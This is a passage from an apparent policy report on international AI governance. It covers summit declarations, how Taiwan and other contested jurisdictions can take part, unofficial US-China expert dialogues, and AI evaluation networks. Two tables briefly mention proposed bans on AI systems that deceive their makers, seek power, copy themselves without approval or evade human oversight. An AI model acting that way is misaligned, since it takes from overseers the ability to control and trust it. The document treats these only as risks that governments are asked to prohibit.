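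In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. Other countries could cite those accounts to hold each government to its position. For the 2026 understanding, which covers far more weapons, they can quote only Bessent.

An unwritten promise can work if it is simple and the other side can see whether it is kept. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but refused to put it in writing. The missiles were gone by the following April, and Moscow could see this. But a promise to keep people involved in military decisions has no end date, and an outside observer cannot tell from watching a drone whether an officer approved its target.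 Bessent's statement is therefore useful mainly as a starting point for negotiation. American negotiators could ask Beijing to put the same sentence into both governments' next accounts, and they would learn something if it refused.

### Four summits and their lists

The first AI summit produced a text that used several of these techniques. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The governments promised to cooperate on identifying risks but signed nothing resembling a treaty. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia are listed with Israel, which neither recognised, and no government had to issue a statement like Ford's.

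Every country on the list is a UN member, and Taiwan, Kosovo and Palestine are missing. The European Union is the only participant that is not a state. It appears under the heading "The countries represented were", so the drafters added a closing note under which references to "governments" and "countries" include international organisations acting within their "legislative or executive competences". The EU therefore counts as a country for this text, but only on subjects where its members have given it powers. The World Trade Organization used a similar note to include customs territories as "countries".

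On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the British government met a smaller group to discuss testing AI models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the EU and ten companies, but not China. The broad declaration kept China in the process, while governments that trusted one another worked on testing, which required access to companies' models.

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in May 2024, mostly online, with ministers meeting in Seoul. The leaders' declaration came from the same ten governments and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley. China was not invited to the leaders' session. It sent a delegation to the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU endorsed. The only Chinese signatory at Seoul was a company, Zhipu AI, which joined 15 others in promising to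 publish plans for managing severe risks.

France hosted the Paris summit in February 2025 and co-chaired it with India. About 60 governments and organisations endorsed its statement, including China, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. Vice-President JD Vance warned against heavy regulation in his speech. The two governments had nearly opposite reasons for staying out, so no single position would have satisfied both. Wording like the Bali declaration's might have, because it would have let each record its own view.

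The signatories of the Paris summit text included the Holy See and the African Union Commission. The Commission is an unusual case because the African Union has a contested member, the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara, although Morocco controls most of the territory. The Commission signed for itself, and the Sahrawi government gained no seat.

The United States again endorsed a summit declaration at New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February, counting both countries and international organisations, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's digital agency, NeGD, later announced further endorsements in *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, and the total reached 91 by the end of the month. The endorsers included the United States, China, Russia, Iran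 and Israel. Iran does not recognise Israel, and the two had fought a war eight months earlier.

India recognises Palestine but not Taiwan or Kosovo, so Palestine is the only one of the three it could have listed without departing from its own policy. China's endorsement is also good evidence that Taiwan is not on the list, since China would not have joined a list that included Taiwan under a heading for countries.

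### Did a longer list cost content?

The first declaration has the strongest warning. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned the difficulty of aligning AI systems with human intent.

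The New Delhi Declaration contains nothing comparable. According to News On AIR, it is organised around seven themes, including energy efficiency, wider access to AI resources, growth, and the trustworthiness of AI systems. The specific frameworks are voluntary, and governments mostly just "took note" of them.

| Text | Endorsers | China | United States | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Possible "catastrophic" harm |
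| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Help with chemical and biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | Yes | No | Praise for earlier safety work, with no new detail |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 | Yes | Yes | Nothing comparable to Bletchley |

Four cases cannot establish that adding signatories dilutes a text, though the table seems to show this pattern. Two comparisons also count against it. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris text, yet it was vaguer than Bletchley's. Bletchley and Seoul had almost the same number of signatories, yet the ministers at Seoul went further. They agreed to work towards thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and gave examples. China's absence may have made that easier, but the ministers were also building on six months of work since Bletchley, and China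 had already accepted the word "catastrophic" there.

Two other changes probably mattered more than the number of governments. The hosts chose different subjects, since France wanted to attract investment and India wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. The American position also changed in January 2025, when Trump replaced Biden. His administration rejected global governance of AI and would not have endorsed a strong safety text in New Delhi, however few governments were taking part. With a willing White House, a host might have got 91 endorsements for Bletchley's paragraph on catastrophic harm, which calls for no specific action.

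Broad participation does limit what governments commit to, however. A group of eleven governments agreed to test models, and no summit has extended that task to all signatories. A host that wants both broad participation and specific commitments could repeat the Bletchley arrangement, with a short shared warning for everyone and a separate text for governments ready to act.

### Do these texts change anything?

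Critics of summit declarations object that governments sign texts that require nothing of them and then do what they had already planned. The objection has some merit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a public institute to test AI models a week before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own on the day governments adopted the declaration. The declaration cannot have led to either institute, but the meeting probably hastened both announcements, since ministers wanted something to present there.

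The scientific report on advanced AI is better evidence. At Bletchley, governments backed a shared review of the research on AI's risks, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated experts to advise him, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report before Paris and a second before New Delhi. Delegates from rival governments therefore had the same account of the evidence at each summit, and the report would probably not exist without the summit series.

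The Seoul summit also had consequences. In an annex to their declaration, the eleven participants in the leaders' session said they intended to connect their testing institutes. Six months later the evaluation network met for the first time, in San Francisco. Nine of its ten founding members had been among the eleven, and the tenth was Kenya. The companies had promised to publish safety plans by the Paris summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around that deadline, but some other signatories missed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published versions of theirs before making the promise.

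Other effects faded when politics changed. Britain took the word "safety" out of its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same that June. No rule prevented either change. The main weakness of the AI summits compared with Helsinki is that they have no session for reviewing governments' conduct. The Final Act committed its signatories to meet again and discuss one another's conduct, so a government that ignored the text had to listen to criticism of its record. At the AI summits, each host writes a new declaration around its own theme, and governments can drop an earlier promise without explaining themselves. A clause asking every endorser to report at the next summit on what it had done about the last text would add little work and create no legal duty.

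### Seats at the next summit

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It recognises Kosovo but not Taiwan or Palestine. Like most hosts, it would probably rather have China there than Taiwan, but it could give Taiwan a way to endorse the result.

The simplest change would be to list "participants" instead of "countries". The title of the Seoul leaders' declaration already attributes it to the "participants attending the Leaders' Session", and nobody objected because every participant was a recognised state or the EU. Seating Taiwan would still require a designation, an invitation and China's tolerance. But the word is worth adopting now, while it is uncontroversial, because if a later host changed the wording in the year it invited Taiwan, the purpose would be obvious.

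A host could go a step further by extending Bletchley's note on international organisations:

> References to "participants" include governments, international organisations and separate customs territories, each acting within its own powers.

Beijing accepted customs territories in the WTO, and the clause would also let it bring in Hong Kong and Macao. Beijing would still object that trade and AI safety are different subjects, as it could in APEC. The clause would not admit Palestine, or Kosovo, which is outside the WTO and regards itself as a state. A heading that does not define its members would suit both better.

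Endorsement by letter would let a jurisdiction support the text without attending the meeting. This has partial precedents. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and several governments joined the New Delhi declaration late. Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles in its separate statement with Washington. A Swiss host could add a sentence to the declaration inviting "others who share these aims" to write to the host, and publish the letters on a separate page under the names their senders used. That page would need its own saving clause stating that publication implies no view on any sender's status.

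The host would then face a milder version of the depositary's problem, because Beijing would ask it to refuse Taipei's letter. It could prepare by announcing before the summit that it would publish every letter from a public authority that supervises AI developers or makers of AI hardware, so that refusing one would break its own rule. China might respond by refusing to endorse any text that contained the invitation. A host that feared this could move the invitation from the declaration to the chair's summary, which participants do not negotiate.

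Taiwan can go further on its own, and no other government can prevent it. In 2009 it passed a law adopting the UN's two main human rights covenants, though the UN refused its ratifications. It then invited foreign human rights specialists to Taipei, and in 2013 ten of them reviewed its first reports much as a UN committee would have. Taiwan could adopt an AI declaration word for word in the same way and ask specialists from several countries to publish a review of how its regulators and chip companies were carrying it out. Most governments that have endorsed the summit texts have never submitted to a comparable review. This would give Taiwan no influence over the next text, and a future government could abandon it.

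## Unofficial talks and experts who speak only for themselves

The foreign specialists who reviewed Taiwan's human rights record in 2013 came as private individuals, so their governments did not have to decide whether Taipei could join a UN covenant. Diplomats call talks between officials track one, talks between private experts track two, and talks that include both groups track 1.5.

### How the rule works

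Organisers of unofficial talks invite individuals rather than governments. The participant list may give each person's employer, usually with a note that this is for identification only. Many meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that wrote it in 1927. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. If the group publishes a text, its members sign as individuals. Officials can then adopt the parts they like or truthfully say that the text is not theirs.

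R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in unofficial talks with China, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the results. He compared the talks with the UN's groups of governmental experts on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments were also free to ignore.

The rule keeps remarks anonymous, which protects speakers from their governments and employers. It also has participants attend in a personal capacity, so what they say does not commit their governments. This second part is the one that helps a contested jurisdiction. A Taiwanese scholar who signs as an individual makes no claim about who represents Taiwan, so a Chinese scholar can sign beside her.

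The same rule works between rivals. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a text on research priorities, includes contributions from a researcher at Huawei, which is under US sanctions, and a member of Japan's public AI safety institute. All the contributors wrote in their individual capacities.

Private participants cannot commit anyone, and they usually lack the legal immunity that official delegates receive. In June 2024 Beijing published guidelines that allow the death penalty in the most serious cases of promoting Taiwanese independence, and within days Taipei advised its people against unnecessary travel to China. A Taiwanese expert could reasonably refuse an invitation to Shanghai, even if the organisers had worded it carefully.

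### Pugwash, from 1957

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and nine others, that urged scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later 22 people from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, at the summer home of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American atomic bomb project, organised the meetings that followed. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, presents the manifesto and the first conference as a model for today's meetings of AI scientists.

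One of the 22 was Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist from Beijing. Neither Canada nor the United States recognised his government, so an official conference in Canada could hardly have seated him. He was invited personally, but he and his colleagues remained under Beijing's control. Chinese scientists stopped attending after 1960 and returned only in the mid-1980s.

The clearest early proposal from Pugwash concerned underground nuclear tests. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but the Soviet Union regarded them as spies. At the London conference of September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, later known as "black boxes". That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators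 wanted more inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

The failure also shows a danger of deniable remarks. Khrushchev believed that an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had privately told a Soviet minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and there was no agreed record to settle the matter.

Pugwash may have had more effect on missile defence. At its 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders rejected the argument at first, but in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting such defences. Matthew Evangelista, who used Soviet archives and interviews for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits these contacts with helping to change Soviet thinking. However, American officials were making the same argument by 1967, and Moscow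 also had financial reasons to limit defences, so these influences are hard to separate.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private groups have occasionally done more than talk. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused. His administration said the Soviets had probably broken an earlier limit on the size of tests, and that a complete ban would be hard to verify.

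Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, took a proposal to Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. On 28 May 1986 their organisations signed an agreement in Moscow for each side to place three seismic stations near the other's main nuclear test site, though the two governments had agreed to nothing similar. By early July, scientists from the University of California were recording seismic data at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet site.

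American estimates of Soviet tests depended on how well the rock under Kazakhstan carried seismic waves. The team's measurements showed that it carried them very well, so a small explosion would be easier to detect than sceptics claimed. In 1987 the two organisations also set off chemical explosions of known size to calibrate the instruments.

The agreement still depended on governments at every stage. Velikhov advised the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and could not have let foreigners work near the test site without Gorbachev's approval. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The State Department would let Soviet scientists visit the Nevada stations only if they also watched a demonstration of its preferred method for measuring tests, and they refused.

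In August and September 1988, the US and Soviet governments each measured one of the other's nuclear explosions, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. Cochran's project came earlier and may have influenced these tests, but the official measurements relied mainly on a cable beside the bomb, a method Washington had promoted for years. His project probably did more to show that Moscow would accept foreign instruments than to design the official experiment.

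The AI equivalent would be a company letting foreign researchers install a device in its data centre to record electricity use or chip activity. A Taiwanese university could take part without anyone recognising Taipei, because laboratories, not states, would sign. A Chinese company would need its government's approval, as Velikhov did, and American export rules might restrict what equipment the researchers could bring. Such a trial could show whether the device worked and whether the owner's secrets stayed safe, but it could not show that a government had declared all its data centres.

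### Taiwanese scholars and a security council

The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), founded in 1993, is a network of research institutes that advises governments on regional security. Each participating country has a committee of scholars, former officials and sometimes serving officials acting in a private capacity. Beijing did not want a Taiwanese committee beside its own, and the dispute delayed China's entry until December 1996.

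Under the compromise, Taiwanese experts could join CSCAP's working groups by individual invitation, in a private capacity. Taiwan would have no member committee and no seat on the steering committee, which runs the network. China also wanted to keep cross-strait relations, which it considers an internal matter, off the agenda. Beijing could accept this because it was dealing with selected people on selected subjects, and the list of members did not imply that Taiwan was a state.

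The experts could join the discussions but gave up their say over who would be invited next. They also could not raise the most dangerous dispute in the region, a large concession in a security body. The arrangement is more useful for technical subjects, such as safety at sea, where Taiwan's knowledge matters and its status does not come up.

CSCAP's advice has sometimes reached governments. Its members drafted a definition and principles of preventive diplomacy in 1999, and the ASEAN Regional Forum, where foreign ministers from the region discuss security, adopted a paper in 2001 that drew on them. Taiwanese scholars can therefore help write advice for the Forum, although Taiwan is not a member and its government cannot attend.

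### Five dialogues between AI scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety is the largest unofficial series of talks on severe AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, convened the first meeting in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

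| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Bans on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, or help with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency agreements between governments, safety guarantees from developers, and funds for research on verification |
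| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, limits that others can verify, and an international body to coordinate them |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Joint work against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, including tests before release |

The signatories are more varied than the convenors. According to the series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, signed in Beijing and Venice. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed in Beijing. The Venice signatories included an Anthropic researcher, an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Some of these people have considerable influence over their institutions' actions, even when they sign only for themselves.

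The London statement is the most recent and the most detailed. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang all signed it, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records. The signatories warned that people with very limited resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to write these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also called for mandatory checks on synthetic DNA orders and cross-border warnings about AI-enabled attacks.

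*Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua AIR, 2026) recommends that "states" recognise the common threat, but gives responsibility for coordination to "leading AI jurisdictions", meaning the United States, China and others with significant abilities to develop, deploy and evaluate AI. The drafters probably had the European Union in mind, which is not a state. The description could also fit Taiwan, and Chinese scientists signed the text.

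None of the published signatories from the first three meetings belongs to an institution in Taiwan, Kosovo or Palestine. Yao grew up in Taiwan and took his first degree there, but he takes part as a dean at Tsinghua. Taiwanese engineers would contribute most on verification, which the Venice signatories wanted to fund, because inspectors would need to understand how chip factories keep their records. The organisers have met twice in China and might lose that access if they invited Taiwanese experts. They could start by inviting them to a small technical workshop in Singapore or Europe.

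### Brookings, Tsinghua and other channels

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run talks on AI and national security since October 2019. The talks are narrower in scope than the scientists' dialogues and happen more often. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The teams met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, helped fund the talks.

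Their most concrete product is a pair of glossaries. Early participants found they used the same words for different things, so each team wrote its own definitions, and the two sets appeared in August 2024. At the Munich round in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Parallel glossaries, like the separate paragraphs of the Shanghai Communiqué, show readers where the two sides disagree, which would help officials interpret a warning from the other government.

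Another series of talks covers the digital economy. Its participants negotiated the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), which makes joint recommendations to both governments on AI and other subjects. Some contacts are single trips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes one in which a small American group went to China shortly before the May 2026 summit to discuss loss of control of advanced AI.

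Officials have a larger part in the China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which dates from 2023. Its third meeting was in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks attended, along with the Asia Society and other American participants, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarises a Chinese state broadcaster's report. AI was on the agenda with trade and political trust, but the report announced no results on AI. The meeting is better evidence that Beijing wanted contact a month before Xi's visit to Washington than that the participants agreed on anything.

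### Official panels of individuals

When governments want expert advice without negotiating it, they set up bodies whose members speak only for themselves. The scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit and the UN's panel on AI both work this way, though governments control who takes part in each.

Governments and international organisations again nominated the panel that advised on the 2026 edition. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the panel gave technical feedback and independent experts had the final say over the content. Neither the report nor its panel endorses any policy. Indonesia and Israel each nominated someone, although Indonesia does not recognise Israel. Taiwan, Kosovo and Palestine are not listed as nominators. But more than 100 experts contributed, and writers and reviewers do not need a government's nomination,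 so the chair could add a Taiwanese chip specialist without asking the panel's governments for a vote.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them from open applications, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Taiwan has no expert on the panel, and the Assembly's list does not appear to include anyone from Kosovo or Palestine.

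Taiwan's exclusion is harder to overcome because no more than two members may share a nationality, and two members are already Chinese. Since the UN treats Taiwan as a province of China, it would probably count a Taiwanese applicant against the Chinese limit. A Palestinian applicant would not face this problem. The rule is meant to spread seats around the world, but it brings the dispute over status back into a body whose members serve as individuals. A limit based on where members work would have had the same result, unless the UN listed Taiwan separately.

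### The pledge on nuclear launch

Human control over nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an idea that moved from unofficial AI talks into an official text. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the aim of keeping humans in control of launch decisions. He noted proudly that Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima in November 2024. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation paid for the talks, went further and credited the endorsement to the glossary, which had come out three months before the Lima meeting.

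But Washington already held this position. The Biden administration wrote it into its nuclear policy in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. The American government therefore cannot have got the idea from the unofficial talks. The talks may have helped on the Chinese side, where Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was a founder of the dialogue and would have known whom to tell. No public record shows that she or anyone else took the proposal to Xi's staff, or that his staff relied on it.

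MacCarthy and Schonander instead say that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and that the two negotiated only when and how to announce the pledge. If so, the unofficial talks could still have shown each side that the other was willing. That is a smaller achievement than the one Forrest describes, and the evidence cannot confirm either.

The incident channel announced in September 2026 is a second candidate. In May, a Tsinghua expert had recommended ways for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, according to aisafetychina's *China, US launch AI dialogue*. But military hotlines are an old idea, and many people were proposing an AI version by then. The influence of the scientists' statements is even harder to trace. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements among those that informed official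 negotiations, but the passage does not identify a sentence that governments took from them. The forums also affected institutions, since Chinese scientists who joined them later helped create China's AI safety institute, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### What the studies can show

Researchers have the same difficulty with track two talks in general. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye found that unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia changed how participants thought about their rivals more often than they changed policy. David Capie argued in *When Does Track Two Matter?* (2010) that the influence of such networks in Asia had varied a great deal, and that scholars should explain when governments listen instead of assuming that they do.

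The most famous success involved two parties that did not recognise each other. Israeli law still banned contact with the PLO when Israeli academics arranged to meet its officials near Oslo. The talks began in January 1993, as parliament was lifting the ban. Israeli officials took over in May, and in September the two sides exchanged letters of recognition and signed an agreement. A deputy foreign minister had backed the academics from the beginning, so the talks were never purely private. They succeeded in opening a negotiation, but the peace process they began later collapsed.

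Studies of track two rely heavily on interviews with participants, who have reasons to exaggerate their influence and may not know what officials read. Officials have reason to understate that influence, because a minister would rather present an idea as the government's own. Confidentiality keeps outsiders from checking either account. Researchers also tend to choose famous cases, such as Oslo, over the many series of talks that ended quietly. They can rarely say what governments would have done without the talks.

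Organisers could, with little effort, make later research easier by depositing dated papers and meeting notes in an archive, closed for ten or fifteen years, with speakers' names removed. A historian could then compare the notes with official drafts from the same months. Some participants would speak less freely if they knew notes existed, so the archive might need to hold only the circulated papers.

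### Preparation, or a substitute for it?

Supporters of unofficial talks argue that officials lack time to work through a difficult subject. Edelman said people in government cannot sit through 100 hours of dialogue or write 50-page studies of every question, but outsiders can. The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, seem to prove his point. The United States sent technical experts and China mostly sent diplomats, so the discussion moved to politics and trade. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who has taken part in the unofficial talks since they began, called the meeting "shambolic".

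The Geneva meeting is also evidence against the supporters. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years by then, and DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that American and Chinese experts were holding unofficial talks on AI in Thailand at about the same time. Years of unofficial contact did not get the two governments to send matching delegations. Good ideas were available, but nobody with authority used them to plan the meeting.

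Critics attribute this to a lack of access. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" between the companies and universities that understand advanced AI and the governments that make decisions. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks, thinks the main obstacles are political and that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than before.

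The two sides may also differ in their access to their own governments. Chinese participants tend to come from state universities or to have held senior posts, whereas the Americans often served in a previous administration. Kahl, for example, worked for Biden and presumably has little influence on Trump's White House. Messages might therefore reach Beijing more easily than Washington, although Chinese participants can overstate their connections too.

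A related complaint is that participants from China repeat their government's line. Some surely do, and an American who wanted an honest private opinion would learn little from them. But a reliable account of the official line can be useful when governments are not talking. Xiao also does more than repeat that line in her article. She criticises Beijing for failing to set out a clear agenda for the new dialogue, which an official spokesperson would be unlikely to do.

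The mix of participants affects what they can discuss. A commentary on China-US Focus objects that most participants in AI track two talks come from foreign policy and the military, with few scientists or company staff. This fits some bilateral talks but not the International Dialogues, where computer scientists dominate. Adding engineers brings a different danger. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, lists the risk that participants disclose what their country's models can do in a cyberattack. Published models and old incidents are safer subjects.

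The most serious objection is that governments can point to unofficial meetings as proof that they are doing something. According to the organisers of the March 2024 Beijing dialogue, Chinese officials afterwards expressed enthusiasm for its list of proposed bans. More than two years later, no agreement between governments has made those bans binding. It is impossible to know whether officials would have acted sooner without the dialogue, but they could praise a non-binding statement without having to do anything.

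Official talks remain necessary. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that approval from the top matters a great deal on the Chinese side because it allows others to engage. Organisers of unofficial talks could send each government a few specific proposals and ask for a written answer by a set date. Some governments would ignore the request, but their failure to answer would at least be public.

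## Evaluation networks: agreements between institutes instead of states

Experts who speak only for themselves cannot commit a public laboratory to run a test or publish the result, but the laboratory's director can. In an agency-level arrangement, technical bodies such as laboratories or regulators sign in their own names, not for their states. Measurement institutes have worked this way since 1999, with Chinese and Taiwanese laboratories among them. Like measurement institutes, the public institutes that test AI models need to know whether scores from different laboratories are comparable.

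### How measurement institutes check one another

Most countries have a national institute that maintains their standards of length, mass, voltage and other quantities. A manufacturer that calibrates its instruments in one country wants customers and regulators elsewhere to accept the certificate. In October 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement in Paris. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises work under the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty, drafted it. The directors needed their governments' approval to sign, but the arrangement is not a treaty and commits only the institutes.

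The institutes earn recognition by measuring the same object, such as a gauge block, a small steel bar that engineers use as a reference for length. A pilot laboratory measures the block and sends it to the next institute, which measures it and passes it on. Each participant reports its result, with an estimate of its uncertainty, before seeing anyone else's. The pilot laboratory measures the block again at the end to check whether it changed along the way.

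The participants then combine the results into a reference value, often a weighted average in which the most precise measurements count most. Each institute receives its difference from the reference value and the uncertainty of that difference at a confidence level of about 95 percent. If an institute finds the block 15 nanometres longer than the reference value, and the uncertainty is 30 nanometres, its result agrees with the others. If the uncertainty is only 10 nanometres, its result does not agree, and everyone can see this because the results go into a public database.

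An institute also publishes a list of the measurements it offers and the accuracy it claims for each. Specialists from other institutes in its region review the claims, and then other regions may challenge them. Reviewers look at the comparison results and how the institute manages quality. An institute with a poor result has to correct its method or claim less accuracy.

The Metre Convention admits only states, so in 1999 its members created a separate status for "Associate States and Economies". Hong Kong became an associate in 2000 and Taiwan in 2002, under the name "Chinese Taipei". A director at the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a research body founded by Taiwan's government, signed for the island's measurement laboratory. China had belonged to the convention since 1977, so Taiwan entered after China, unlike in the fisheries commission. Beijing probably tolerated this because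 associates have no vote, the category includes economies, and it already accepted the name in sport and APEC.

Associates take part in comparisons mainly through regional organisations. Taiwan's laboratory and China's national institute both belong to the Asia Pacific Metrology Programme, so they can measure the same objects and review each other's work. But Taiwan had no vote when the treaty's member states redefined the kilogram in 2018, although its laboratory had to adopt the new definition.

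The arrangement is still in force and has grown to cover institutes from roughly a hundred states and economies, as well as four international organisations. Associates pay an annual subscription and don't need a new invitation each year, so their status is much more secure than Taiwan's old seat at the World Health Assembly.

### Ten members and a new name

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the same ten members that founded it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The organisers chose them without applying a published test. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul summit statement that led to the network and seemed likely to join. But in September 2024 two members of the American cabinet announced that Kenya would be the last founding member, according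 to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. At the time, France, Kenya and Australia had not yet named an AI safety institute. Candidates therefore needed the organisers' approval but not a finished institute.

China did not have that approval. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Washington did not invite China to the founding meeting in San Francisco. But DigiChina found that individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, so the organisers excluded the Chinese government but not all Chinese scientists.

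The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members dropped the word "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes, and emphasised measurement. This should make the network easier for outsiders to join, because measuring a model doesn't commit anyone to a view of how dangerous it is.

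American officials do not describe the network as neutral, however. The US centre for testing AI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national measurement institute. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), one of the centre's aims in the network is that AI practices should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Beijing would notice that phrase, and any American official who proposed admitting China would have to explain it.

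In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement on testing. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report enough for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the results are, and check whether safeguards work in different languages and cultures. Members could not agree on how much evaluators should share about tests of dangerous abilities.

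They met again in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping records, and drawing out a model's best performance. The guide, which builds on an earlier NIST document, is public, so testers in Beijing or Taipei can follow it now, but they have no part in writing the next one. That guide will probably concentrate on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools.

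The network is less purely an arrangement between institutes than the measurement arrangement is. Governments signed its founding statement, and its press releases usually list the members as countries. NIST describes it as "government bodies from ten countries", although one of the ten is the European Union. UK AISI's July page has a better formula for contested jurisdictions because it refers to institutes "in" Australia, Canada and the rest, so each place name gives a location rather than a party to an agreement.

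### Three rounds of joint testing

The network's joint tests resemble the measurement comparisons, with a model in place of the gauge block. Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights (the numbers that make it work) were public. They examined its general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts when summarising a text, and its abilities in several languages. The exercise was a trial run, and its main lessons were about method, such as how much seemingly small choices in running a test could change the score.

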